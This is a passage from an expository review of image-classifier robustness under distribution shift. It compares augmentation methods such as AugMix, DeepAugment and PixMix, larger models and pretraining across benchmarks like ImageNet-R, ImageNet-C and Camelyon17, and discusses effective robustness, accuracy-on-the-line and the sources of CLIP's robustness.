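loss = L(p(x), y) + λ · JS(p(x), p(x′), p(x″))

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the original picture. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the classifier's three sets of predicted probabilities lie from their average. It is zero when all three agree, so training pushes the classifier to give the same answer for the original and altered pictures. Across four network designs, AugMix cut the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 29.0% to 12.5%.

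DeepAugment gets its alterations from a second neural network, one that takes in a picture and puts out a picture. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one designed to compress images and one to sharpen low-resolution ones. Normally each would return something close to its input. The method works as follows:

1. Damage the network's weights at random, for instance by setting some to zero or reversing their signs.
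2. Pass a clean training picture through the damaged network, and at random layers distort the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its output.
3. Save the output with the label of the original picture.
4. Repeat for the whole training set with both networks, which gives two distorted copies of ImageNet.
5. Train the classifier on the clean pictures and both distorted copies together.

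The objects stay recognizable, but the distortions are much more varied than rotations or added noise. The two networks' training before the damage seems to matter little. A variant that used networks with random, untrained weights had an error of 57.6% on ImageNet-R, slightly lower than the original pair's 57.8%.

### The result on ImageNet-R

These are the main error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report. The middle column uses ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes.

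| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
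| ResNet-152, a larger model | 6.8% | 58.7% |

The core of the argument is that DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on renditions by 10.7 points while raising the error on ordinary photographs by only 0.1. Relative robustness (τ) is +10.7 by definition. Effective robustness (ρ) must have risen by at least as much, because the model's ordinary accuracy fell slightly, and any upward-sloping trend line, however it is fitted, predicts lower accuracy on renditions for a less accurate model.

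The usual route to robustness is a larger network. ResNet-152, which has 60 million parameters to ResNet-50's 25.5 million, improved on ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ordinary photographs and 5.2 points on renditions. Augmentation gave about twice the improvement on renditions without enlarging the network. It also helped a ResNeXt-101 with 88 million parameters, where the two methods cut the ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 47.9%, while the error on ordinary photographs went from 6.2% to 6.1%.

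Adversarial training, by contrast, produced the smallest gap between the two columns but the worst error in both.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain the gains by texture bias, the hypothesis that convolutional networks, the type in the table, recognize objects largely by surface texture. A network that identifies leopards by their fur will have trouble recognizing a plastic one. Augmentation that scrambles texture should make the network rely more on shape. The results fit this account reasonably well, because speckle noise, which leaves most of the texture in place, helped much less than the methods that distort it heavily. Some of style transfer's success might come from repainting training photographs in the manner of artworks, since many of the test pictures are artworks, but this explanation is harder to apply to DeepAugment.

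Hendrycks and colleagues consider the result clear evidence that robustness interventions can help with natural shifts. It does not show how often such gains occur, and Taori and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same models.

### Artificial corruptions and real blur

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by roughly 19 points, while its error on clean ImageNet images rose from 23.9% to 24.2%. Researchers usually report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error, which divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's and averages the results, so AlexNet scores 100. On that scale, ResNet-50 improved from 76.7 to 53.6.

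A more striking comparison is between two versions of the larger ResNeXt-101, one trained on about a billion Instagram pictures and the other on ImageNet with both augmentations. The Instagram version had a lower error on clean pictures (17.8% against 20.1%) but a higher error on corrupted ones (51.7 against 44.5). Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that augmentation beat a thousand times more labelled data. Their claim holds for corruptions but not for ImageNet-R, where the Instagram version did far better.

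There is some doubt about how unfamiliar the test corruptions were. AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as brightness and contrast changes, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe DeepAugment's distortions as separate from the benchmark's too. But *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a later paper with some of the same authors, compares a group of noise-based methods separately because they sometimes nearly overlap with the test corruptions. The group includes two versions of DeepAugment. The detailed scores give this worry some support, since ResNet-50's corruption error fell by an average of about 37 points across the three kinds of noise, compared with 24 for blur and 14 for the weather group. Still, even the weather gain is too large for overlap with noise to explain all of the improvement.

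Real Blurry Images allows a more direct check because its blur occurred naturally. ResNet-50's error fell from 58.7% to 51.7% with both augmentations, and ResNet-152 reached 54.3%. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped here, and models ranked similarly on real and artificial blur. This is evidence against the view that success on synthetic shifts has little to do with success on natural ones, at least when the two shifts resemble each other.

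However, the gain on the real photographs was only about a third of the gain on ImageNet-C's blurs, where the same model improved by about 20 points. The test set also has only 1,000 pictures, so each error rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. That makes the seven-point gain over ResNet-50 convincing, but the lead over ResNet-152 much less so.

### Where augmentation failed

The shop fronts are the clearest failure. These are the error rates on each test set:

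| Training | Same source | Older camera | 2017 | 2018 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| With AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% | 55.4% |
| With style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| With DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% | 59.1% |

An older camera or an earlier year made little difference to any model, so augmentation had little to fix. Testing on shops in France roughly doubled every model's error. AugMix recovered 1.3 of the 29.5 points that ResNet-50 lost, and DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, made the classifier worse in every condition. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops have different designs and stand in buildings of a different style. A network can't learn those differences from images with scrambled textures. They suggest that augmentation may mainly correct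 texture bias, or that existing augmentations aren't varied enough to imitate a change in architecture.

The researchers ran this test only on augmentation. Google's rules let them keep each version of the data for just 30 days, so they couldn't try larger models or pretraining. The result therefore can't show that scale would have done any better in France.

Hendrycks and colleagues could compare all four kinds of method on DeepFashion Remixed, and no method stood out. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on familiar pictures and averaged 55.1 on shifted ones. AugMix raised these scores by 2.8 and 2.2 points, and ResNet-152 raised them by 2.4 and 2.0. Even random erasure, which deletes rectangles from training pictures to imitate hidden objects, improved the score on heavily hidden garments by only 1.4 points, less than style transfer did. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that only ordinary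 performance appears to matter in this setting, as the rival view predicts.

The clothing dataset, DeepFashion Remixed, may also be a harsh test because its pictures can have several labels, while the successes all came from pictures with one label. Steven Basart, who co-wrote the paper, reports in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to carry over to tasks with several labels per picture. The thesis lists this among its main criticisms of the field. So the type of task may partly explain the failure, along with the type of shift.

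Augmentation also did little for accuracy on ImageNet-A. DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 3.9%, while ResNet-152 reached 6.1% and a newer architecture about as deep as ResNet-50 reached 14.6%.

Hendrycks and colleagues summarize these findings in a table they call highly simplified. A plus means there is evidence that the method helped, while a minus means there is either evidence against it or no evidence for it.

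| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | Not tested |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | Not tested |
| Data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | Not tested |

No method improved robustness on every shift tested. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that robustness isn't a single quantity like accuracy, and that researchers should test new methods on several shifts. They suspect that much of the conflict in the literature comes from wanting one benchmark to represent all the others.

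Larger models have the most plus signs, so a sceptic can argue that someone who had to choose one method without knowing the shift would choose scale. That is a fair reading, but the table records only whether a method helped, not by how much. On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the best augmentation helped considerably more than moving to ResNet-152. The methods can also be combined, as the ResNeXt-101 results show, so the choice between augmentation and size is partly artificial.

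### PixMix and what came after

Improving one kind of robustness can damage another. For instance, some strong augmentations make a model worse at detecting images that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues looked for a method that would avoid such trade-offs.

PixMix mixes training photographs with pictures that have a complex structure but show no particular object. The researchers downloaded 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic pictures that strongly activate some part of a network. A training photograph, sometimes slightly altered first, goes through up to four rounds of mixing and keeps its original label. Each round adds or multiplies in either one of the downloaded pictures or another altered copy of the photograph.

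On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, ordinary error fell from 23.9% to 22.6% and mean corruption error from 78.2 to 65.8. On a second set of corruptions, chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, error fell from 61.0% to 44.3%. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, and it became better at detecting pictures from unknown classes. Error on ImageNet-R fell modestly, from 63.8% to 60.1%. Style transfer reached a lower error there, 58.5%, but reduced ordinary accuracy. Every method tested on ImageNet fell to zero accuracy against even a small adversarial change.

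In one of their side experiments, a change that improved accuracy made the classifier less robust. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they replaced the fractals and feature visualizations with 300,000 ordinary pictures from the internet. The classifier's error on clean pictures fell slightly, from 20.3% to 19.6%, but its error on corrupted pictures clearly rose, from 30.5% to 34.5%.

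Much of the later work still studies artificial corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness and lists many successors to AugMix. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), the leading method on one public ranking for small images is NoisyMix, which combines AugMix and its consistency loss with added noise. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) attributes AugMix's lasting success to its producing many altered images close to each original, whereas PixMix produces only a few. *MoireDB* (2025) proposes replacing PixMix's fractals with interference patterns generated by formula, because some of the fractal art is under copyright.

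These papers show that augmentation keeps improving results on corruptions. They provide less evidence that it helps with natural shifts, where the 2020 results on renditions and blur are still the main evidence.

### Does augmentation still help pretrained models?

Most classifiers in 2020 were trained on ImageNet alone. Current ones usually start from a network pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, which may already include the variation that augmentation imitates. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, classifies 87.8% of ImageNet-R correctly, so a gain of ten points on that test is now barely possible.

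There is also evidence that augmentation and data can substitute for each other. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) compares networks trained on unlabelled pictures with and without elaborate augmentation. Given enough pictures and long enough training, both reach the same accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests that augmentation mostly acts as extra data. But this comparison tested ordinary accuracy, and the gains of 2020 were interesting because they didn't show up in ordinary accuracy.

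The broadest recent test under shift points the other way. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, evaluated 26 methods on 168 combinations of training and test data, and simple augmentations did best overall. Three of their datasets come from real applications: wildlife cameras, satellite images and tumour slides from different hospitals. These are the average accuracies on those three:

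| Model | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Vision transformer | 50.6% | 70.9% |

Augmentation did nothing for the networks trained from scratch and added 6.5 to 8.7 points to the pretrained ones. If pretraining made augmentation redundant, the pattern should be reversed. But the last two rows weaken the case that augmentation is special, since a larger pretrained model did about as well without it. The table also gives accuracy under shift, not effective robustness. Jeon and colleagues found that augmentation improved ResNet-18 on their controlled datasets even without a shift, so part of the benefit on the real data may be better accuracy in general. And pretraining on ImageNet is modest by current standards.

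Experiments that start from stronger models find that the benefit of further training depends on what the model has already learned. DINO is a vision model that learned from unlabelled pictures, partly by matching different crops of the same picture. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) reports that crops and mild geometric changes already barely affected DINO, so further training on them helped little. Under heavy noise, however, a small add-on network raised accuracy from 58.2% to 86.2%.

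In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a model pretrained on two billion web pictures. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on unfamiliar distortions, because the web is full of blurry and badly compressed pictures. So they invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The pretrained model's accuracy on these averaged 57% in a 16-class test. After training on ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions, it averaged 88%, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

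So a model trained on a huge dataset can still learn from altered pictures. But Li and colleagues ran this experiment to check that the distorted pictures were still recognizable, and they say explicitly that it isn't a sensible way to make models robust. The model was trained on the same distortions it was tested on. AugMix and DeepAugment were meant for the harder task of preparing a network for changes that nobody had specified.

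Knowing the change in advance seems to matter a good deal for practical shifts. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains from general-purpose augmentation as marginal and inconsistent. Augmentations designed for a particular shift do better. For wildlife cameras, researchers paste the animals onto other backgrounds, and for tumour slides they vary the stain colours, which differ between hospitals. Both require an expert to work out what will change. Wang and colleagues automate this step by blending each training picture with unlabelled pictures from the place where the model will be used. Their method scored 3.0% to 9.1% higher than general-purpose methods on wildlife, tumour, birdsong and galaxy data. A similar method might have helped with the French shop fronts, but only for a team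 that already had photographs from France.

The same question now arises in robotics. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, start from large pretrained networks, and developers often refine them further by trial and error. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which this refinement made robots better at carrying out tasks but brought little or no improvement when backgrounds and textures changed. In 2020, augmentation helped image classifiers handle these kinds of change, which are still a weakness in models with far more pretraining.

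## Why the two sides read the same models differently

Both sides have tested the same augmented classifiers, and their results agree. Hendrycks and colleagues published the models they had trained with DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through damaged neural networks. Taori and colleagues added these models to the testbed and measured how far each one lay from the trend line. For the two models that combine DeepAugment with AugMix, effective robustness in percentage points came out as follows:

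| Test set | What changes | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, similar procedure | −0.08 | +0.25 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | +10.2 | +11.2 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions | +14.2 | +13.2 |

The 10.2 points on ImageNet-R are close to the 10.7-point gain over a plain ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues measured. The difference probably arises because the plain model starts slightly below the line. The ImageNet-C figure is also impressive, since a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the benchmark's own corruptions reached only 13.3.

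On ImageNetV2 the augmented ResNet-50 is almost exactly on the line. A plain ResNet-50 has an effective robustness of −0.77 there, so augmentation may have helped by about 0.7 points, but the testbed's four ResNet-50s with ordinary training on the full ImageNet set differ by more than that, ranging from −0.77 to +0.31. DeepAugment without AugMix did a little better, at +0.73, but that is small compared with the roughly 12 points these models lose on this test.

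Someone who judges augmentation by ImageNetV2 will conclude that it barely improves robustness, while someone who judges it by ImageNet-R will conclude that it works very well. Both have measured correctly, but they disagree about which test set better represents the images a classifier will be used on.

### Which shift stands for the real world

The best argument for ImageNetV2 is that its shift was unintended. Recht and colleagues tried to copy the procedure used to build ImageNet, and accuracy still fell by more than ten points. If a careful team can produce such a shift by accident, ordinary users will constantly run into similar ones. The drawback is that a method's failure on ImageNetV2 doesn't show what the method lacks.

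ImageNet-R has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The change in style is large and fairly well understood, and people still recognize the objects, but few users need to classify images such as embroidered lighthouses. A sceptic might also point out that the same paper introduced ImageNet-R and DeepAugment. However, AugMix and style transfer both predate the test set, and each gained about five points on it.

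Taori and colleagues present training on more diverse data as the only intervention that improved robustness to multiple natural shifts. Results in their own appendix make this harder to accept. Besides the gain on ImageNet-R, they found that DeepAugment's effective robustness on single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, was comparable to that of models trained on several corruptions at once. One such model, a ResNet-50, had an effective robustness of +4.8 and a relative robustness of +5.0 on the YTBB-Robust frames. YTBB-Robust has only 2,530 images and its categories match ImageNet's poorly, which are reasons to discount this result, but YTBB-Robust is still a natural shift on which simple augmentation helped.

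Training on extra data also gave uneven results. On ImageNet-R, the best model trained on more data had an effective robustness of +29.1, far above the best result from augmentation, but several ResNets trained on YFCC photographs or on the full ImageNet collection were near or below zero.

Counting the shifts on which a method works can't settle the matter, because the count depends on which test sets researchers happened to build. Augmentation, for example, would look better on a list of renditions and blurry photographs than on a list of French shop fronts. The testbed's main analysis covers seven natural shifts, four of them from the same two video collections. Taori and colleagues say they chose shifts that earlier work had used extensively, and that these are only a few of the possible ones.

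What a user needs is an average over the shifts they expect, weighted by how often each will occur:

expected gain = Σ p(s) · τ(s)

Here p(s) is the share of pictures affected by shift s, and τ(s) is the method's relative robustness on it. DeepAugment alone gained 6.1 points on ImageNet-R and lost 2.4 on the French shop fronts. If those two results carried over to a single product, DeepAugment would be worth using when shifts like ImageNet-R's made up more than about 28% of the shifted pictures. The tasks are too different for anyone to rely on that number, but the calculation shows that the choice of method depends on p. Neither side has data on p, so both could accept every measured τ and still recommend different methods.

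### When effective and relative robustness come apart

Choosing between effective and relative robustness makes little difference on ImageNet-R for the ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, since both are above ten points, but it makes a large difference for adversarial training.

One of the video tests takes a frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to people. The model scores a point only if it classifies all of them correctly. The score therefore depends on the worst of many tiny variations, as in an adversarial attack, so adversarial training ought to help. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness. However, Taori and colleagues calculated the relative figure from the ResNet-50s alone, whose effective robustness averaged +4.3 points.

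These models change their answers less from frame to frame than their accuracy would predict. But they are also wrong much more often, so an ordinary ResNet-50 still gets more of the difficult clips right. The loss was much smaller on YTBB-Robust, where the ResNet-50s averaged +3.9 in effective robustness and −0.7 in relative robustness.

Effective robustness can even increase after a useless change, such as the random guessing that Miller and colleagues describe. If a classifier scores 76% on ImageNet and 64% on ImageNetV2, which is close to the line, replacing a quarter of its answers with random guesses lowers the scores to 57% and 48%, because guesses among 1,000 classes are almost never right. AlexNet, which has about the same ordinary accuracy as the altered classifier, scores 44% on ImageNetV2. The altered classifier is therefore roughly four points above the line, although its relative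 robustness is −16.

The testbed contains less extreme versions of this. A ResNet-50 trained on motion blur has an effective robustness of +1.49 on ImageNetV2, about the same as the models trained on a billion Instagram pictures. But its ordinary accuracy is 67%, compared with 76% for the same network trained without the blur. That is a good reason to focus on models more accurate than ResNet-50, as Taori and colleagues did when they singled out extra data.

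These grounds don't justify dismissing adversarial training, though. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network with added denoising layers had an effective robustness of +22.7 and a relative robustness of +5.7. It was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart on ImageNet photographs but more accurate on renditions. That result isn't typical of the method, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did 4.7 points worse on renditions than the plain one. Taori and colleagues leave open how and why adversarial training helps here.

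The two measures can also rank good models differently. An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, another method that uses adversarial examples, classified 57.8% of ImageNet-R correctly, the highest score in the testbed without extra data, and had an effective robustness of +7.5. The ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix classified about 52% correctly but had an effective robustness of +11.2. The EfficientNet is the better choice for someone who needs to classify cartoons, but a researcher deciding which training method to develop further learns more from the ResNeXt-101, because much of the EfficientNet's lead comes from being a better classifier in general.

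### What success on corruptions predicts

If robustness to corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts, researchers could test methods cheaply on altered pictures. Taori and colleagues computed this correlation for several natural test sets, leaving out the standard models:

| Natural test set | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 |
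| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 |

The answer depends heavily on the natural shift and, for ImageNet-R, also on which models are included. The 0.35 correlation covers models trained on more data, adversarially trained models and all other interventions together. When Taori and colleagues kept only the other interventions, mostly augmentations and architecture changes, the correlation rose to 0.76. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight line accounts for 12% of the variation in the whole group and 58% in the smaller one.

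The low figure matters to someone choosing among models of every kind. Corruption scores are a poor guide for that person, partly because a model can do well on renditions in other ways, such as by training on a huge collection of web pictures. The high figure matters to a researcher comparing augmentation methods, who can reasonably use ImageNet-C as a first screen before testing on renditions. It also supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that work on synthetic shifts can improve performance on a natural one. But Taori and colleagues calculated it after noticing the pattern in a plot, and the two models with DeepAugment and AugMix score very high on both tests, which can raise a correlation considerably.

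Neither figure shows that training on a corruption will improve robustness elsewhere. The testbed includes a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. Changing the saturation lowers its accuracy by only 1%, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. On a video test, though, its accuracy fell by 18%, almost as much as the ordinary model's 19%, even though an earlier study had found a strong correlation between robustness to colour changes and robustness on video.

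### Tissue slides from a new hospital

All of these comparisons assume that a trend line exists. Miller and colleagues looked for one in Camelyon17, a dataset of small images cut from slides of lymph node tissue. The model classifies each image by whether it contains tumour. The training slides come from several hospitals, and the shifted test slides come from another hospital that stains and scans tissue differently.

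Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so a hospital that picked the model with the best ordinary accuracy could get an excellent classifier or a useless one. A linear fit between the two accuracies had an R² of 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so luck in training doesn't explain the spread. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet didn't tighten the relationship either (R² = 0.05).

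The researchers used data augmentation, randomly varying the colours of the training images to imitate the differences between hospitals. This considerably raised average accuracy at the new hospital and narrowed the spread. R² rose to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over training runs. This is good evidence that an intervention can matter where ordinary accuracy is uninformative. But the researchers knew what was likely to change and designed the augmentation for it. All the augmented models had fairly high ordinary accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker ones would follow the same line.

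Part of the disorder may come from the test set. The dataset comes from 50 slides, with only ten in the shifted test set, and images from the same slide look alike. A model that handles one slide badly will therefore get thousands of images wrong. To measure this effect, Miller and colleagues built artificial test sets of airplanes and cats by making many altered copies of a few pictures. The fit improved from an R² of 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of distinct pictures per class grew from a handful to 100 or more. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less.

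The correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness can also be weak because the ordinary test is too easy to separate the models. In an early version of the wildlife-camera dataset, the training and ordinary test sets contained photographs from the same bursts, often of the same animal seconds apart. Pretrained models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test but varied widely on new cameras. The correlation was much stronger in a later version, which split the photographs by date.

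### When higher accuracy makes a model worse

A stronger criticism is that out-of-distribution performance can fall as in-distribution performance rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed such cases because the models they tested were too similar.

They returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer from ten new random starts for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained 24,000 more with a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features of the image. For almost every network, the ordinary models with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to have slightly lower accuracy at the new one. The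 pattern was obvious among the more varied models, whose accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones, then peaked and fell.

When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar ordinary accuracy and very different accuracy after the shift. An earlier large study had reported this pattern and found no trade-off.

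A small example shows how a trade-off can arise. Suppose a model has to predict a number y from a reliable clue x, where y = x + ε and the error ε has variance 1. Using x alone gives a mean squared error of 1, before and after the shift. Now add an unreliable clue s = y + αn, where n is random noise, also with variance 1. In the training data α is 0.5, so s is nearly a copy of the answer. The best prediction there is x + 0.8(s − x), with an error of

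0.2² + 0.8² × 0.5² = 0.2

If the shift raises α to 3, the same prediction has an error of

0.2² + 0.8² × 3² = 5.8

The extra clue cut error on ordinary data by four-fifths but made error on shifted data almost six times as large. Teney and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for linear models. They also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five further datasets. Two of the clearest examples were research papers whose subjects change over time and pictures of land birds and water birds on misleading backgrounds.

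Effective robustness (ρ) would be badly misleading where the trend line between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift slopes downwards. A method can then gain accuracy under shift by giving up ordinary accuracy and still have ρ = 0, because the line already predicts the gain. Selecting models by ordinary accuracy, which is common practice, would discard the most accurate models under shift before anyone had tested them on it.

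The charge of sampling too narrowly is weaker against Miller and colleagues' positive results than against the study that found no trade-offs. Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception, and they did test partly trained models on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, where the models stayed on the line. In addition, specialized algorithms gained little over ordinary training even when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used examples from the test source to choose the settings.

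Teney and colleagues concede that it is difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur, and that the best methods on Camelyon17 beat all their models on both measures by adding knowledge about the task. The trade-off they found is a limit of one way of training, and a better method can avoid it. This is a stronger reason to improve methods than to accept lower ordinary accuracy.

### Noisy labels and larger datasets

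The trend can also reverse when models memorize wrong labels. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was misleadingly associated with the correct label. When they also corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every one, networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. The correlation was positive without the corrupted labels, and positive but weaker when the networks did not memorize every label.

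The useful features of a picture can't account for a wrong label, so a network that fits the label has to use details unrelated to the task. Each detail has a small effect, but a shift in the data that changes many of them at once can overwhelm the useful features. More data can make this worse, since a fixed rate of mislabelling produces more wrong labels to memorize. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger datasets raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy under shift, as long as some labels were wrong.

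This challenges the expectation that scale alone produces robustness, but the conditions for it are strict. The researchers deliberately added the misleading association to the satellite data, a noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the finding about larger datasets comes from a simple linear model. On the original satellite images, Miller and colleagues found one of their clearest linear relationships between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

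The two groups' theories are also closer than their papers' titles suggest, because both allow for a line and for its failure. In the simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, the reversal was strongest when the shift pushed directly against the features the classifier relied on. It faded into the usual positive correlation as the angle between them approached 90 degrees. The random shift that Miller and colleagues assumed is almost always close to that angle, and they note that the line can break down if someone chooses the shift's direction based on the models. Neither theory shows how often real shifts push against the features a model depends on.

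### Whether a clean line is a fault in the test

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular test sets can't answer that question because they mostly leave such changes out. The paper focuses on spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work in the training data and fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that sees cows mainly on grass and camels mainly on sand, and so labels any animal on grass a cow. If the test set also shows cows on grass, the shortcut still works, and a model that uses it more will score better on both tests.

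Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift in the data exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts. They prove that under these conditions, the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data disappears. Most of the leading test sets they examined still show a line. They argue that ordinary training has matched specialized methods partly because the tests used shifts that don't involve the problem those methods address. They recommend looking for events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

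This is a serious objection to using a clean line as evidence that shortcuts do little harm, but a weaker objection to the line itself. ImageNetV2 was an attempt to replicate a dataset, and it can show how models cope with an accidental change in photographs whether or not it catches shortcuts. A defender can also reply that if relying on shortcuts rarely lowers accuracy on naturally collected test sets, it may rarely do so in ordinary use either. Discarding every test set with a line would make it impossible to check this.

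Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, answer this defence using existing test sets. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for groups of examples on which the line breaks down, and they found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Average accuracy on the whole test set can therefore rise steadily with ordinary accuracy even when accuracy on some of the pictures does not.

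A search for exceptions will find some in almost any large collection, much as selecting a classifier's mistakes produced ImageNet-A. This result is more persuasive because the pictures in each group share a recognizable feature, which random errors usually wouldn't. But it doesn't show how often users will encounter such pictures. For users who do, the average over the whole test set is the wrong measure, and so is any effective robustness calculated from it.

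## Whether choosing training data counts as robustness research

People who say that robustness comes from "scale and data" are combining two changes to a training set. A laboratory can add more pictures from the source it already uses, or add pictures from other sources, which usually makes the dataset larger too. If quantity alone made classifiers robust, robustness would be a by-product of enlarging datasets. But if it depends on which pictures go in, somebody has to work out which to choose, and that looks much more like robustness research.

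### More pictures of the same kind

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity by training models on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's training images and evaluating them on ImageNetV2. The models with less data were less accurate, but they stayed on the trend line. Next they removed whole classes, leaving 500, 250 or 125, and compared all the models on the 125 classes they had in common. Accuracy changed again, but effective robustness didn't. Miller and colleagues later found the same pattern with random subsets of CIFAR-10.

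These experiments only cover datasets smaller than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues suggest that extra data might start to improve robustness once ordinary accuracy is close to its ceiling, but subsets of ImageNet can't test this. A random half of ImageNet also has the same mix of pictures as the whole, whereas datasets usually grow by adding new sources. That may be why some of the testbed's models trained on extra data were more robust than their ordinary accuracy would predict, while none of the subsampled models were.

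### What made CLIP robust

A much larger gain came from CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) and trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training with a contrastive loss makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and CLIP picks the closest one. This is called zero-shot classification because the model is never trained on labelled examples of the task.

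Radford and colleagues found that every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift shrank by up to 75%. One large CLIP model scores 76% on ImageNet, the same as a plain ResNet-50, but it classifies 89% of ImageNet-R correctly, compared with 36% for the ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lose about 6 points instead of the usual 12.

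Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model can't exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet because it has never trained on ImageNet. But CLIP also differed from a standard classifier in several other ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of the gain:

- the size of the training set
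- the kinds of pictures in it
- the use of captions during training
- the wording of the captions used for classification
- the contrastive loss

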